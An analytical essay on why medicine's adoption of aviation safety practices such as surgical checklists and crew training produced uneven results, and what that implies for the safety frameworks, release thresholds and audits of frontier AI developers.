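# What medicine's difficulty importing aviation safety practices implies for frontier AI development

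## Aviation's safety system and what medicine took from it

Around 2000, hospitals in the United States and Britain began in earnest to copy the safety practices of commercial airlines, including checklists, team training, error reporting and independent investigation. These practices were developed for a very different industry, and the results in medicine have been uneven. The companies that build the most capable AI systems are now copying some of the same practices, and they can learn what can go wrong from medicine, which started about twenty-five years earlier.

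### How the parts of airline safety depend on each other

Before a new type of airliner can carry passengers, a national regulator must certify that its design meets written standards. The same regulator licenses the pilots. In the United States this is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and its standards are a minimum. The law requires airlines to work to the highest degree of safety whether or not the FAA is watching, and if an airline falls below the minimum, the agency can stop a single flight or ground the airline's whole fleet (Flight Safety Foundation, 1998). Certification seems to work well. According to a National Academies report on the process, malfunctioning aircraft systems contributed only slightly to the accident rate, so much of the remaining risk lies in what people do with a working aircraft.

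Airlines therefore prescribe much of what crews do. *Safety in Healthcare* (Fuzier, Izard et al., 2023), a review co-written by an anaesthetist and an Air France captain, describes the main methods. Checklists are deliberately short and contain only the few actions that could cause an accident if a pilot forgot them at that stage of the flight. Pilots also use "flows", fixed sequences of actions that each pilot performs in the same order every time, so that an interruption is less likely to make them miss one. When the pilot at the controls changes heading, altitude or speed, the other pilot confirms the new setting. A pilot who receives an instruction must repeat it back, because "OK" would not reveal a misunderstanding. Below 10,000 feet, the "sterile cockpit rule" restricts conversation. Pilots may spend no more than 60 hours on duty in any seven days, and in February 2015 a Paris–New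 York flight diverted to Manchester to keep its crew within the working-hours rules.

None of this helps much if a junior pilot sees a mistake and keeps quiet. In 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on the runway at Tenerife. In the usual account, retold in a Society of Hospital Medicine blog post, a flight engineer suspected that another aircraft was in the way but did not feel able to press the point with his captain. After this and other disasters, the industry developed crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate, share the workload and challenge a superior's mistake. *Error Reduction in Healthcare Through Team Training and Cultural Transformation* (Shoja, Ventura Rodriguez et al., 2025) traces this training through six generations. It began with communication on the flight deck, then brought the whole crew into joint training, became part of all flight training, and finally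 expanded to cover managing errors and outside threats. It became compulsory in US civil aviation in 1998.

The parts of aviation's safety system back each other up. Suppose a crew taxis out with the flaps (the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed) still retracted. The pilots should have set them during the flow, their memorized setup routine. If they didn't, the checklist should catch the omission, and the second pilot is trained to point it out. If both pilots miss it, an alarm sounds when they apply take-off thrust, and they abort. Afterwards, they can report the near miss to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary and confidential scheme that AHRQ's *How Safe Is Our Health Care System?* presented to health officials as a model. If the aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, investigates. The board sends more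 of its recommendations to regulators than to any other single party, according to the workplace-safety magazine ISHN, and the regulator can then require every airline that flies that type of aircraft to make the change.

A checklist for one type of aircraft depends on every aircraft of that type being alike and every crew having learned the same procedures. A near-miss report is of little use unless it reaches someone who can change the design or the training. The accident board can't enforce its findings, so it relies on a regulator with the power to act on them. But ISHN attributes the improvement beyond the legal minimum to voluntary collaboration between airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA rather than to more rules.

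### The 1999 report and the borrowing that followed

Doctors had compared their own safety record with aviation's before 1999. In 1994 the American surgeon Lucian Leape equated deaths from medical harm in the United States with three jumbo-jet crashes every two days. *The Moment of Patient Safety* (Sirrs, 2024) quotes this line as typical of the language that got policymakers' attention. *To Err is Human* (Kohn, Corrigan and Donaldson, 2000) turned the comparison into policy. The Institute of Medicine, an advisory body to the US government, released the report in late 1999. It estimated that between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans died in hospital each year because of medical errors.

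Those figures are extrapolations from two studies. A study of New York hospitals found adverse events, meaning harm to a patient caused by care rather than by the illness, in 3.7% of admissions, and 13.6% of those events ended in death. Applying both rates to the 33.6 million US admissions of 1997 gives about 169,000 deaths. The upper figure assumes that somewhat more than half of these were preventable. The lower figure comes from a study in Colorado and Utah, which found lower rates (2.9% and 6.6%).

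Kohn and colleagues presented aviation as a model for health care. They wrote that health care was "a decade or more behind other high-risk industries" in basic safety, whereas US commercial aviation had no deaths in 1998. They noted that aviation had a designated agency to set priorities and monitor progress, and they asked Congress for an equivalent, a Center for Patient Safety with initial funding of $30 to $35 million a year. They also asked for compulsory national reporting of deaths and serious injuries, a separate system for voluntary, confidential reporting of lesser errors, and legal protection of the data. They thought anything less than a 50% cut in errors within five years would be irresponsible. Britain acted at about the same time. A Department of Health report in 2000 estimated that one in ten patients admitted to hospital suffered an adverse event, over 850,000 a year, and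 the government set up a National Patient Safety Agency in 2001 and a national reporting system in 2003.

Then the borrowing began in earnest. The US government commissioned a search of other industries for methods with evidence behind them, which *Drawing on Safety Practices from Outside Healthcare* describes. Over the following decade hospitals took over:

- **Checklists.** The best known is the World Health Organization's 19-item Surgical Safety Checklist, which a surgical team goes through before anaesthesia, before the first incision and at the end of the operation. Trials of it have given conflicting results.
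- **Team training.** Anaesthetists had adapted crew resource management for simulators early on. In 2006 the US Department of Defense and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) released TeamSTEPPS, which Shoja and colleagues call the national standard.
- **Reporting and investigation.** Health services built reporting schemes, some on NASA's model, and took up root-cause analysis, a method of tracing an error back to the conditions that made it likely.
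- **Small cockpit habits.** At one French cancer hospital a nurse who programs a morphine pump asks a colleague to confirm the settings. Staff in some hospitals wear a badge while preparing chemotherapy so that nobody interrupts them.

Hospitals did not adopt several of aviation's safety practices. European law limits doctors' and nurses' hours, but Fuzier and colleagues report that many still work more than 12 hours at a stretch and more than 48 hours a week. They also found that hospital alarms are poorly defined, whereas cockpit alarms have two clear levels of urgency. Nurses and doctors still train mostly apart, while airline crews train together. No agency oversees American hospitals as the FAA oversees airlines. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, cuts payments for certain harms that patients acquire in hospital, but its two lists of these harms are narrow.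 When federal inspectors reviewed a national sample of patients for HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, only 5% of the harm they found was on one list and 2% on the other. ASPE's *Environmental Scan on Targeting Improvements in Patient Safety Through Alternative Payment Models* (June 2026) still listed a unified national approach among the things that might revive progress.

Medicine mostly took the parts of aviation's safety system that a single ward or hospital could adopt by itself. It mostly left the parts that need an authority over all hospitals, although Kohn and colleagues had asked for both.

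### How safe hospital care is now

The most careful recent study, *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates and colleagues, 2023), drew a random sample of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. Nurses searched each record for entries that earlier research had linked to harm, and doctors then judged whether harm had occurred and whether better care would have prevented it. At least one adverse event occurred in 23.6% of admissions. Of the 978 events, the doctors judged 22.7% preventable and 32.3% serious or worse. Drugs were the most common cause (39%), followed by surgery and other procedures (30.4%). Harm that was both preventable and serious occurred in 1.0% of admissions.

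Seven patients died from adverse events, and the reviewers judged one of those deaths preventable. A single death is too little evidence to settle whether preventable deaths have fallen since the 1999 estimate. One death in 2,809 admissions scales up to about 12,000 a year on the 1997 admission count, which would be a large improvement, but the usual 95% interval around a count of one runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, or from about 300 to 67,000 deaths a year. The researchers also cautioned, as MDedge reported, that the hospitals might not be typical and that the reviewers' agreement with each other was only fair.

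Later national figures are far lower than the Massachusetts one, mostly because adverse events were counted differently. AHRQ's *Patient Safety Learning Labs Advance Research and Practice* (2025) gives the share of Medicare hospital stays with at least one adverse event as 7.1% in 2021 and 5.2% in 2023.

| Source | Patients | What counted as harm | Share with harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York study used in 1999 | Hospital admissions, 1984 | Adverse events, narrow criteria | 3.7% |
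| Bates and colleagues | 2,809 admissions, 11 Massachusetts hospitals, 2018 | Any adverse event | 23.6% |
| HHS OIG | 770 Medicare patients, national sample, October 2018 | Any harm, including temporary harm | 25% |
| AHRQ | National sample of Medicare stays, 2023 | A fixed list of more than 40 event types | 5.2% |

The 3.7% and 23.6% rates aren't directly comparable because the older study used narrower criteria, as Fierce Healthcare pointed out. Trends measured with a single method are more reliable, but they disagree. HHS OIG found harm in 27% of Medicare patients in 2008 and 25% in 2018, a difference too small to mean much in a sample of 770. Over nearly the same period, according to AHRQ's *Quality and Safety Review System (QSRS)*, adverse events fell by 31 to 39% among patients who had major surgery or came in with a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. AHRQ was tracking specified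 events, and hospitals have had national campaigns against several of them, such as infections and falls. Hospitals have probably become better at preventing the harms that are tracked, with much less change in the total. The fall since 2021 is also consistent with this explanation, although starting from a pandemic year makes the improvement look larger.

Crash rates don't have these problems, because a fatal airline crash is public and unmistakable. Around 2007, US airlines had one in about 4.5 million departures, according to the Society of Hospital Medicine. In a hospital, somebody has to decide whether harm occurred. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, a review of studies that used the same general method as the Massachusetts team, reports that between 7% and 69% of admissions had an adverse event, depending on the study, and that between 7% and 93% of the events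 were preventable. Some of that spread must reflect real differences between hospitals and countries, but hardly all of it. Hospitals' own monitoring systems are not a reliable alternative. Federal inspectors reported in 2025 that these systems had missed 49% of the harm that patients suffered in October 2018, according to TechTarget.

The rates also have different denominators: aviation's is the departure, a short, standard operation on healthy people, while medicine's is the admission, which can last weeks, involve dozens of procedures and begin with a patient who is already dying. The doctors who reviewed cases for HHS OIG judged 56% of the harm unpreventable, often because the patient was so frail, and aviation has no real equivalent of that category. The jumbo-jet comparison drew attention, but it compared an estimate based on reviewers' judgements with a simple count of crashes. Hospitals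 are clearly more dangerous than airliners, but it is much harder to say how much of the difference better safety practices could remove.

### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These models are very large neural networks trained on text, images and computer code. They can answer medical questions, draft contracts and write software, though nobody designed them for any one of those jobs. Developers offer the models to the public as chat assistants and sell other businesses access to them. People also increasingly use them as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, running programs and using websites with little supervision.

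Several of these companies have published safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In its framework, a company says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These capabilities typically include helping to make biological weapons and breaking into computer systems. A framework serves some of the same purposes as aircraft certification, but the developer writes the standard, carries out much of the testing and can revise the standard later.

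AI developers have borrowed safety practices from aviation and other hazardous industries. Their frameworks contain release thresholds, which are stated levels of capability or risk at which the company must add safeguards or halt. Some developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms were writing these long before AI developers were. Developers also publish reports on some incidents, have let outsiders investigate a few serious failures, and have started to accept outside audits of their safety practices.

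## What makes a borrowed practice superficial

A company can copy a checklist, an audit or a release threshold within weeks, but a copy that looks identical to the original may still prevent no harm. Moving a safety practice from the industry that developed it to another is a *transfer*. A transfer is *superficial* when the second industry adopts the visible form of the practice without reproducing what made it reduce harm.

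In one step of the surgical checklist, before the first incision, everyone in the operating theatre gives their name and role, and the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses each mention their concerns about the patient. If this works mainly because a nurse who has already spoken once finds it easier to speak again when she sees a mistake, then the transfer is superficial in a hospital where the team recites its names but the surgeon still snaps at anyone who interrupts him.

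Other failures look much the same from outside. A nurse may tick the boxes after the operation even though the team never paused to go through them. The hospital has then written the practice down but doesn't follow it. A team may go through every item with care and gain nothing, because the hospital already did everything on the list or because the list doesn't work anywhere. Or the hospital may still be adopting the practice, with the list posted and team training scheduled but not yet held.

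The remedy depends on why the practice is failing. Closer supervision helps when staff skip the practice, but when they perform it without whatever made it work in aviation, supervision mostly improves the paperwork. A hospital should drop a useless practice and allow more time for an unfinished one. But managers can call a superficial practice "unfinished" for years, so it is fair to ask them for a completion date.

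Sociologists call the gap between what an organisation professes and what it does *decoupling*. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations set up offices and rules partly because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them, and then keep those rules from interfering with daily work. In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished policy–practice decoupling, in which staff ignore a rule, from means–ends decoupling, in which they follow it, often at some expense, but doing so does little to achieve the rule's goal. They expected means–ends decoupling to spread because outside monitoring makes rules harder to ignore but no more useful.

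A superficial transfer is a case of means–ends decoupling in which the practice served its goal in its original industry but doesn't in the new one. Showing that a transfer is superficial therefore requires evidence that the practice worked in the original industry, evidence that it doesn't work in the new one, and some idea of why.

### Four questions

Nobody can observe the cause of a practice's success directly, so it helps to ask four questions about any borrowed practice.

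1. **Does it change costly decisions?** Airlines' duty-hour limits do, as the flight diverted to Manchester showed. If a rule has never cost anybody a delay or a sale, it may only describe what people were going to do anyway.
2. **Is the original cause of its success present?** Answering this takes a theory of what the cause was. For a cockpit checklist, part of it is standard aircraft and standard training.
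3. **Can an outsider detect and penalise its absence?** The FAA can ground an airline's whole fleet. A regulator who can check only that a form exists will not catch a superficial practice, because the form is the part that the organisation did adopt.
4. **Would outcome data show it failing?** Most harm to patients is hard to count, but deaths after surgery are a partial exception.

The transfer is superficial by definition if the original cause is missing and nothing has replaced it. The other three answers are indirect evidence. A practice that never changes a high-stakes decision is probably not preventing much. If neither outsiders nor outcome data can show that a practice is superficial, it can survive for decades.

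### The surgical checklist, in eight hospitals and then in Ontario

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reported the result that made the checklist famous. The researchers followed 3,733 patients at eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, before introducing the checklist, and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no control group because the researchers thought staff would carry the habit from operating theatres with the checklist to those without it.

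Haynes and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know why the checklist worked. It may have improved the timing of antibiotics. The list asks whether the patient has had them within the hour before the incision, and three of the hospitals moved the injection from the ward to the operating theatre as a result. Across all eight hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 56% to 83%. Better communication may also have helped, since every hospital had to add introductions, briefings and debriefings. The improvement could also reflect the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to perform better when they know that somebody is studying them. Having a data collector in the room made no difference, but everyone at these hospitals could know about the study even without an observer present.

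The results for individual hospitals don't settle the matter. At one, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, almost entirely because of fewer wound infections, while correct antibiotic use rose from 30% to 96%, which suggests the antibiotics were responsible. This hospital doesn't explain the whole result, since without it complications would still have fallen overall from about 10% to 7%. At another hospital, 94% of patients already received all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked. That figure didn't change, but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At a third, adherence to the six steps slipped from 67% to 64% while complications fell from 7.5% to 5.5%. At these last two hospitals, the improvement must have come from something other than the six steps, such as better teamwork, the effect of being studied, or luck.

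Ontario's health ministry then unintentionally created a much larger test by requiring hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before adoption with three months after, covering more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals. All of these hospitals adopted a checklist between June 2008 and September 2010, 37 of them in a single month. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%.

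Perhaps Ontario's surgical teams didn't really use the list. Hospitals reported 92% compliance in the spring of 2010 and at least 98% from then on, but they were reporting on themselves. Lucian Leape, the surgeon who had compared medical deaths with jumbo-jet crashes, wrote the editorial that accompanied the study, which The Hospitalist covered under the headline *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where, after the list became compulsory, teams completed all of it for only 39% of operations. The odds of dying fell by more than three quarters for patients whose teams completed the list, but did not improve for those whose teams completed only part of it. Teams probably finish the list more often when the patient is stable, which leaves sicker patients in the other group, and Urbach and colleagues thought this kind of selection probably explained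 much of the difference.

Or perhaps teams used the list but lacked the training that makes it work. Ontario's ministry did not require formal team training. Apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies that found large effects either added extensive team training or used a much longer list that covered care from before the operation until discharge. If training was missing, Ontario's checklist was a superficial transfer. But 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some special programme or teaching when they introduced the list, and the early adopters, which were presumably keener, did no better than the late ones.

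Ontario may also have had less to gain. About 61% of the operations there were day surgery, and a fifth were eye operations. At the four high-income hospitals in the 2009 study, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which isn't statistically significant either, although complications clearly fell.

The Ontario figures are also consistent with a modest benefit. The 95% interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. If the measured difference were real, it would mean roughly 60 fewer deaths in three months, which would be well worth having from such an inexpensive practice. The study does rule out a benefit close to the halving of deaths that the first study found.

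The Ontario result is therefore weaker evidence of a superficial transfer than it first appears. A large effect found in eight closely studied hospitals did not recur when a whole province adopted the same checklist, but the result doesn't show whether teams skipped the checklist, performed it without the missing ingredient, or never had as much to gain. Ontario did poorly on the question about outsiders, because the ministry could see each hospital's percentage but not whether anybody in the theatre was listening. It did better on outcome data, because the province's ordinary health records let five researchers discover within four years that the expected benefit hadn't arrived.

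### Team training in the veterans' hospitals

If borrowed practices fall short because staff don't talk to and challenge one another, training them to do so should help. The US Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for military veterans, tried this nationally. Its training drew on crew resource management and began with two months of preparation. Each hospital then closed its operating theatres for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They practised challenging one another over safety risks and using a checklist to run briefings and debriefings. Coaches telephoned every quarter for the next year.

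*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had received the training with 34 that were still waiting for it. Deaths fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others.

| Study | Group | Deaths before | Deaths after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haynes and colleagues | 8 hospitals in eight countries, checklist | 1.5% | 0.8% |
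| Urbach and colleagues | 101 Ontario hospitals, checklist | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Neily and colleagues | 74 veterans' hospitals, team training with checklists | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Neily and colleagues | 34 veterans' hospitals, not yet trained | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Comparisons are safer within a row than between rows, because the studies covered different mixes of operations and counted deaths slightly differently.

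The last two rows show that the trained hospitals started with a higher death rate than the untrained ones and finished with the same rate. This could be because hospitals tend to improve after an unusually bad year, with or without training. Neily and colleagues tried to account for this by matching hospitals on their earlier death rates, size, complexity and location, and the decline was still about 50% greater in the trained group. They also found that each additional quarter in the programme was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations.

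Hospitals' readiness could partly explain that second finding, although an apparent dose-response relationship like this one usually strengthens a causal claim. The hospitals with the most quarters of training were those that trained earliest, and regional directors had ranked their preferred dates by how ready their hospitals were, so more training would tend to go with more readiness. The bias could also run the other way, because the hospitals that most needed training may have trained first, as Paddock reported for Medical News Today. Matching removes only measured differences, and readiness wasn't among the variables.

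*Cluster randomized trial to evaluate the impact of team training* (2016) covered 31 hospitals that had already introduced the checklist, some of which were randomly assigned to further aviation-based team training. Major complications fell by about as much in both groups, so the trial detected no added benefit from the training. Because of the random assignment, the trial is better evidence about the training itself than the veterans' programme is, and it weakens the explanation that Ontario's checklist failed only because of a lack of training. The veterans' programme also included a year of coaching and had support from senior leaders, which might explain its better results. AHRQ's account of the programme lists leadership support first among its lessons.

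### Infections in Michigan and in England

*Design approaches for developing quality checklists in healthcare organizations* (Kwong, Cole and colleagues, 2025) traces much of medicine's interest in checklists to a project in Michigan's intensive-care units between 2003 and 2005. Patients there often have a catheter in a large vein, and bacteria can enter the bloodstream along it. The project used a checklist to make sure staff followed proven infection-control steps. Bloodstream infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days after 16 to 18 months, according to the study abstract quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*

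Besides the list, the programme let nurses stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency, and regularly gave units their own infection figures. Stopping a procedure gives something up, if only a little, and the figures would have shown if the practice was failing. The main mechanism also works in any hospital, since clean hands and disinfected skin keep bacteria out of the blood. Judging by the four questions, this should have been one of the easier practices to copy.

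The English health service did copy it, under the name Matching Michigan. Infections in English intensive-care units also fell steeply, but they had been falling before the units joined, and the decline didn't speed up after the training. Other infection-control campaigns had probably caused much of it. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look responsible for the whole improvement. The original Michigan study was itself a before-and-after comparison, so other causes may also have contributed to its result, though a fall of about 80% is hard to attribute entirely to them.

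### The argument from medicine to AI

The case for expecting AI developers to repeat medicine's experience has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A safety practice reduces harm because of certain conditions in the industry that uses it.
2. Medicine lacked some of those conditions, and the practices it took from aviation did less good there.
3. Frontier developers lack those conditions too.
4. So the same practices will probably do less good in AI development than their record in aviation suggests.

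Some practices depend on the conditions around them much more than others. When a checklist item prompts a specific, effective act, most of what makes it work is copied along with it. An antibiotic given on time, for example, works even if the surgeon is a bully. But an item that invites the team to raise concerns depends on people feeling free to raise them.

Thomassen, Espeland and colleagues (2011), in *Implementation of checklists in health care; learning from high-reliability organisations*, interviewed eight experienced checklist users from settings including a nuclear plant, offshore drilling, a submarine training centre and an air ambulance service. They drew 84 pieces of advice from the interviews and judged 17 of them, about a fifth, not transferable to health care. This was the opinion of a small group of researchers, and nobody tested whether following the advice made patients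 safer. The interviewees were wary of copying. They wanted checklists to come from inside the organisation, to answer a problem that staff already recognised, and to leave room for common sense. One warned of people who go through a checklist without being mentally present.

A harder objection, from aviation's own history, is that perhaps an industry can adopt the practices first and develop the conditions later. Aviation's checklists spread after a 1935 crash that killed two expert pilots, who had taken off without releasing a lock on the control surfaces. *Crew resource management in the ICU* (Haerkens, Jenkins and van der Hoeven, 2012) describes aviation as a hierarchical working environment until the Tenerife collision of 1977, and a NASA workshop developed crew resource management only in 1979. So for four decades pilots used checklists in cockpits where juniors were reluctant to challenge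 the captain, and aviation still went on to become extremely safe.

This objection does defeat the strong claim that a practice is useless until every condition is in place. But the checklist didn't solve the problem of authority in the cockpit. The industry addressed that with a separate training programme, and only after the deadliest accident in aviation history. Regulators then specified which subjects the training must cover, in what depth, and how often crews must repeat it. The industry built the missing conditions deliberately and rather slowly. A frontier developer that cites early aviation in its defence should therefore be able to say which conditions it is building and who will make it finish.

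Medicine's disappointing results may have come from hospitals implementing the practices badly, rather than from conditions that medicine lacked. There is plenty of support for this. Kwong and colleagues reviewed 29 studies of how health-care organisations designed their checklists and found that few gave the eventual users real power over the final version. Of the 92 Ontario hospitals that gave researchers copies of their checklists, only nine had written their own, which is close to the opposite of what Thomassen's interviewees recommended. If poor implementation was the cause, AI developers could avoid the same results by implementing the practices properly.

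Poor implementation and missing conditions are hard to separate, because an industry without anyone to set a standard will tend to implement practices unevenly. Haerkens and colleagues attribute much of the success of aviation's crew training to the regulators' standard, and note that medical versions have no international standard and vary in content, length and follow-up. The veterans' hospitals could implement the training thoroughly because they belonged to a single organisation whose leaders could order every hospital that performed major surgery to take part. If their result is real, it suggests that authority was one of the missing conditions. Parts of medicine did succeed, though; anaesthesia, for example, greatly reduced its own mishaps.

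The benefit of aviation's safety practices may not have shrunk at all when medicine adopted them, since nobody knows how large it was in aviation. When Thomassen and colleagues asked how organisations validated their checklists, the main answer was that no serious accidents had followed their introduction, which surgeons would not accept as proof. Medicine tested the practices far more strictly than the industries it borrowed them from, so some of the disappointment may reflect careful measurement of practices whose reputation was inflated. Even so, practices that produced large benefits in committed, closely watched hospitals produced small or undetectable ones when authorities spread them widely. That is a warning for AI, since frontier developers would like regulators and the public to rely on such practices in routine use.

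*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest argument that much of AI safety work is already ritual. Drawing on studies of disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, it describes *symbolic compliance*, in which an organisation displays the signs of safety without reducing risk. Its main example is the documents developers publish to describe their data and models. Kroll and colleagues find little research on whether these improve safety. The documents can help if staff use them to make decisions, but on their own they reassure people without reducing risk.

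They argue that testing a model is of little use if leaders routinely release it after it fails, and that a checklist is of little use if nothing happens to people who ignore it. They make a similar point about appointing an official critic. In experiments on team decisions, a person assigned to play devil's advocate has limited effect when colleagues know that the dissent is part of the procedure. An organization can easily copy the title, but a critic also needs independence, access to information and some power over the decision.

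Their evidence is much stronger for disasters in other industries than for frontier developers. Most of their AI cases involve systems such as a health-care algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients, and they reject the concern about extreme future AI that motivates much of the frontier companies' safety work. They show that symbolic compliance is a common failure that could plausibly occur in AI, but they do not measure how much of any particular company's safety framework is symbolic.

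Kroll and colleagues also supply the best counter-example. Large technology companies use a discipline called site reliability engineering to keep complicated, constantly changing internet services running with few failures. Engineers and managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have, its "error budget". If the service exceeds the budget, they delay launching new features. Leaders can often override the rule, but doing so is difficult by design and requires a written review afterwards. The companies also rehearse disasters and examine their failures. Several of these habits resemble aviation's, and they do change costly decisions.

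So the culture of software companies doesn't rule out safety discipline. But everybody can see an outage, and it loses customers at once, so the company has its own reason to keep the promise. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests in both the short and the long run, Kroll and colleagues think the commitment has to come from outside, such as from regulation. Frontier developers may therefore have the right conditions for preventing outages but not for preventing harm to outsiders. The third premise has to be checked for each condition and each type of harm.

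"Less good" could still be a great deal of good, and the argument gives no way to estimate how much. A bleaker prediction is that imported practices could make things worse. Flying is understood well enough that the people who write a cockpit checklist know roughly what belongs on it, but much of AI research isn't. If a developer imports a burdensome procedure that doesn't fit the work, and cannot simulate the failures it is meant to prevent, staff will start to cut corners. Usually nothing bad will happen, and cutting corners will become normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the Challenger launch, where managers had come to accept known faults because earlier flights had survived them. The procedure would then reassure outsiders even though staff had learned to ignore it.

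This prediction is plausible for elaborate checklists but much less plausible as a claim about every borrowed practice. A habit of reporting mistakes without fear, or of telling a senior colleague that he is wrong, doesn't require anyone to know in advance what will fail. The prediction also concerns staff behaviour, so a developer could check it by recording how often teams skip a step and what happens when they do.

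Checking whether a practice reduces harm is harder. Ontario's hospitals performed more than 100,000 operations in each three-month period, and about seven patients in every thousand died, so researchers could compare deaths before and after the checklist was introduced. Developers can't make such a comparison for safeguards that stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, because that may never happen or may happen once. They would have to judge those safeguards by indirect evidence, such as tests and simulated attacks. For smaller, frequent failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, developers could run a study much like Ontario's, and unlike Ontario's ministry, they could often assign the safeguard at random.

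## Open-ended use and the missing specification

An airliner has one job, and its manufacturer specifies the weights, speeds, altitudes and weather in which it can do that job safely. General-purpose AI models have no such specification. People use the same model for many unrelated jobs, and some of next year's uses haven't occurred to anyone, including the developer. A system is in *open-ended use* when nobody has determined in advance what people will use it for or under what conditions.

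Open-ended use is distinct from complexity, which depends on how many parts a system has and how they interact, and from unpredictability, which is how hard it is to tell what the system will do in a given situation. An airliner is extremely complex, but its use is narrow. A roulette wheel is unpredictable by design, but it is simple and has only one use. A kitchen knife is simple and predictable, but people use it to chop onions, open parcels and attack each other. General-purpose models are complex, unpredictable and open-ended, and these properties require different remedies. Engineers handle complexity with analysis and backups, and they can handle a good deal of unpredictability by testing more. Neither helps much when use is so open-ended that they don't know which situations to analyse or test.

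### Operating conditions in aviation and medicine

Certification depends on *operating conditions*, the stated range of uses and environments in which a system has been shown to be safe. Engineers and regulators need them to decide what to test and when the testing is enough. After an accident, investigators use them to determine whether the aircraft was defective or the crew flew it outside its limits.

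Aviation applies the same logic to software. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that the main standard, DO-178C, requires documentation and traceability throughout a program's life. An engineer must be able to link each piece of code to a written requirement and to the tests that check it, which is impossible if nobody has written the requirement.

The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly because of its intended use, such as screening job applicants. That criterion doesn't fit general-purpose models, so the Act judges whether they pose a "systemic risk" by their capabilities, which it presumes are high enough if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Kierans and colleagues support the distinction because a model's capabilities can create dangers before anyone deploys it. But a computing threshold only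 identifies which models need attention and doesn't specify what those models should do.

Medicine has always had trouble stating operating conditions. A hospital has little choice over its patients, and two people who need the same operation may differ in age, weight, other illnesses and the drugs they already take. Webster (2002) argued that a patient connected to medical equipment forms a system with many more ways to fail than any man-made object, including an aircraft. The work varies too. Haller, in *Improving patient safety in medicine*, points out that most industrial safety methods need a clearly defined work process, and that many hospitals lack standard processes and reliable long-term measures of results. The checklist item "flaps set" has one right answer for a given take-off, whereas the right next step for a confused 80-year-old with a fever on a general ward may depend on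 facts that nobody has established yet.

### Anaesthesia, the exception

Industrial safety methods did not fail in anaesthesia, so complexity and varied patients can't be enough to defeat them. Webster thought that anaesthetising a patient was probably more complex and unpredictable than flying a plane. Anaesthetists also treat everyone from healthy young adults to people who are about to die, and grade them from 1 to 5 by how ill they are. *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues, 2012) pooled 87 studies covering 21.4 million anaesthetics and found that the death rate around the time of surgery ranged from 557 per million in grade 1 to 273,534 per million in grade 5, a nearly 500-fold difference.

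Yet anaesthesia is the specialty other doctors cite as a model of safety, probably because its task is narrow. An anaesthetist has to keep one patient unconscious, breathing and supplied with oxygen for a few hours, using a fairly standard machine. Instruments can measure much of what matters from second to second.

*Anaesthesiology as a model for patient safety in health care* (Gaba, 2000) gives several other reasons for the specialty's lead. Anaesthesia is dangerous and has no therapeutic benefit of its own, so anaesthetists tend to be cautious. The specialty also attracted engineers. Malpractice insurance costs soared in the 1970s and 80s, and the profession's leaders were willing to admit that anaesthesia had a safety problem. The Harvard hospitals then wrote standards for basic monitoring, and the national society of anaesthesiologists adopted similar ones. The standards required a qualified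 anaesthetist to stay with the patient throughout. Later versions added the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood through the skin, and the capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath.

Equipment design changed as well. Haller describes how industrial safety experts rank safety measures from most to least effective: remove the hazard, build in a safeguard, add a warning, train people and write procedures, and finally hand out protective gear. Anaesthetists used all five. They replaced halothane, an anaesthetic gas that could damage the liver, with safer drugs. They fitted oxygen and nitrous oxide hoses with incompatible connectors so that nobody can attach the wrong hose, and added interlocks that stop the machine from delivering a mixture with too little oxygen. Checklists and team training, which make up much of what medicine borrowed from aviation, belong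 to the fourth category, training and procedures.

A connector that fits only one socket works no matter who is on duty or how tired they are. But its designer has to know exactly which hoses must never connect to which sockets, and that is possible only because the task is so well defined.

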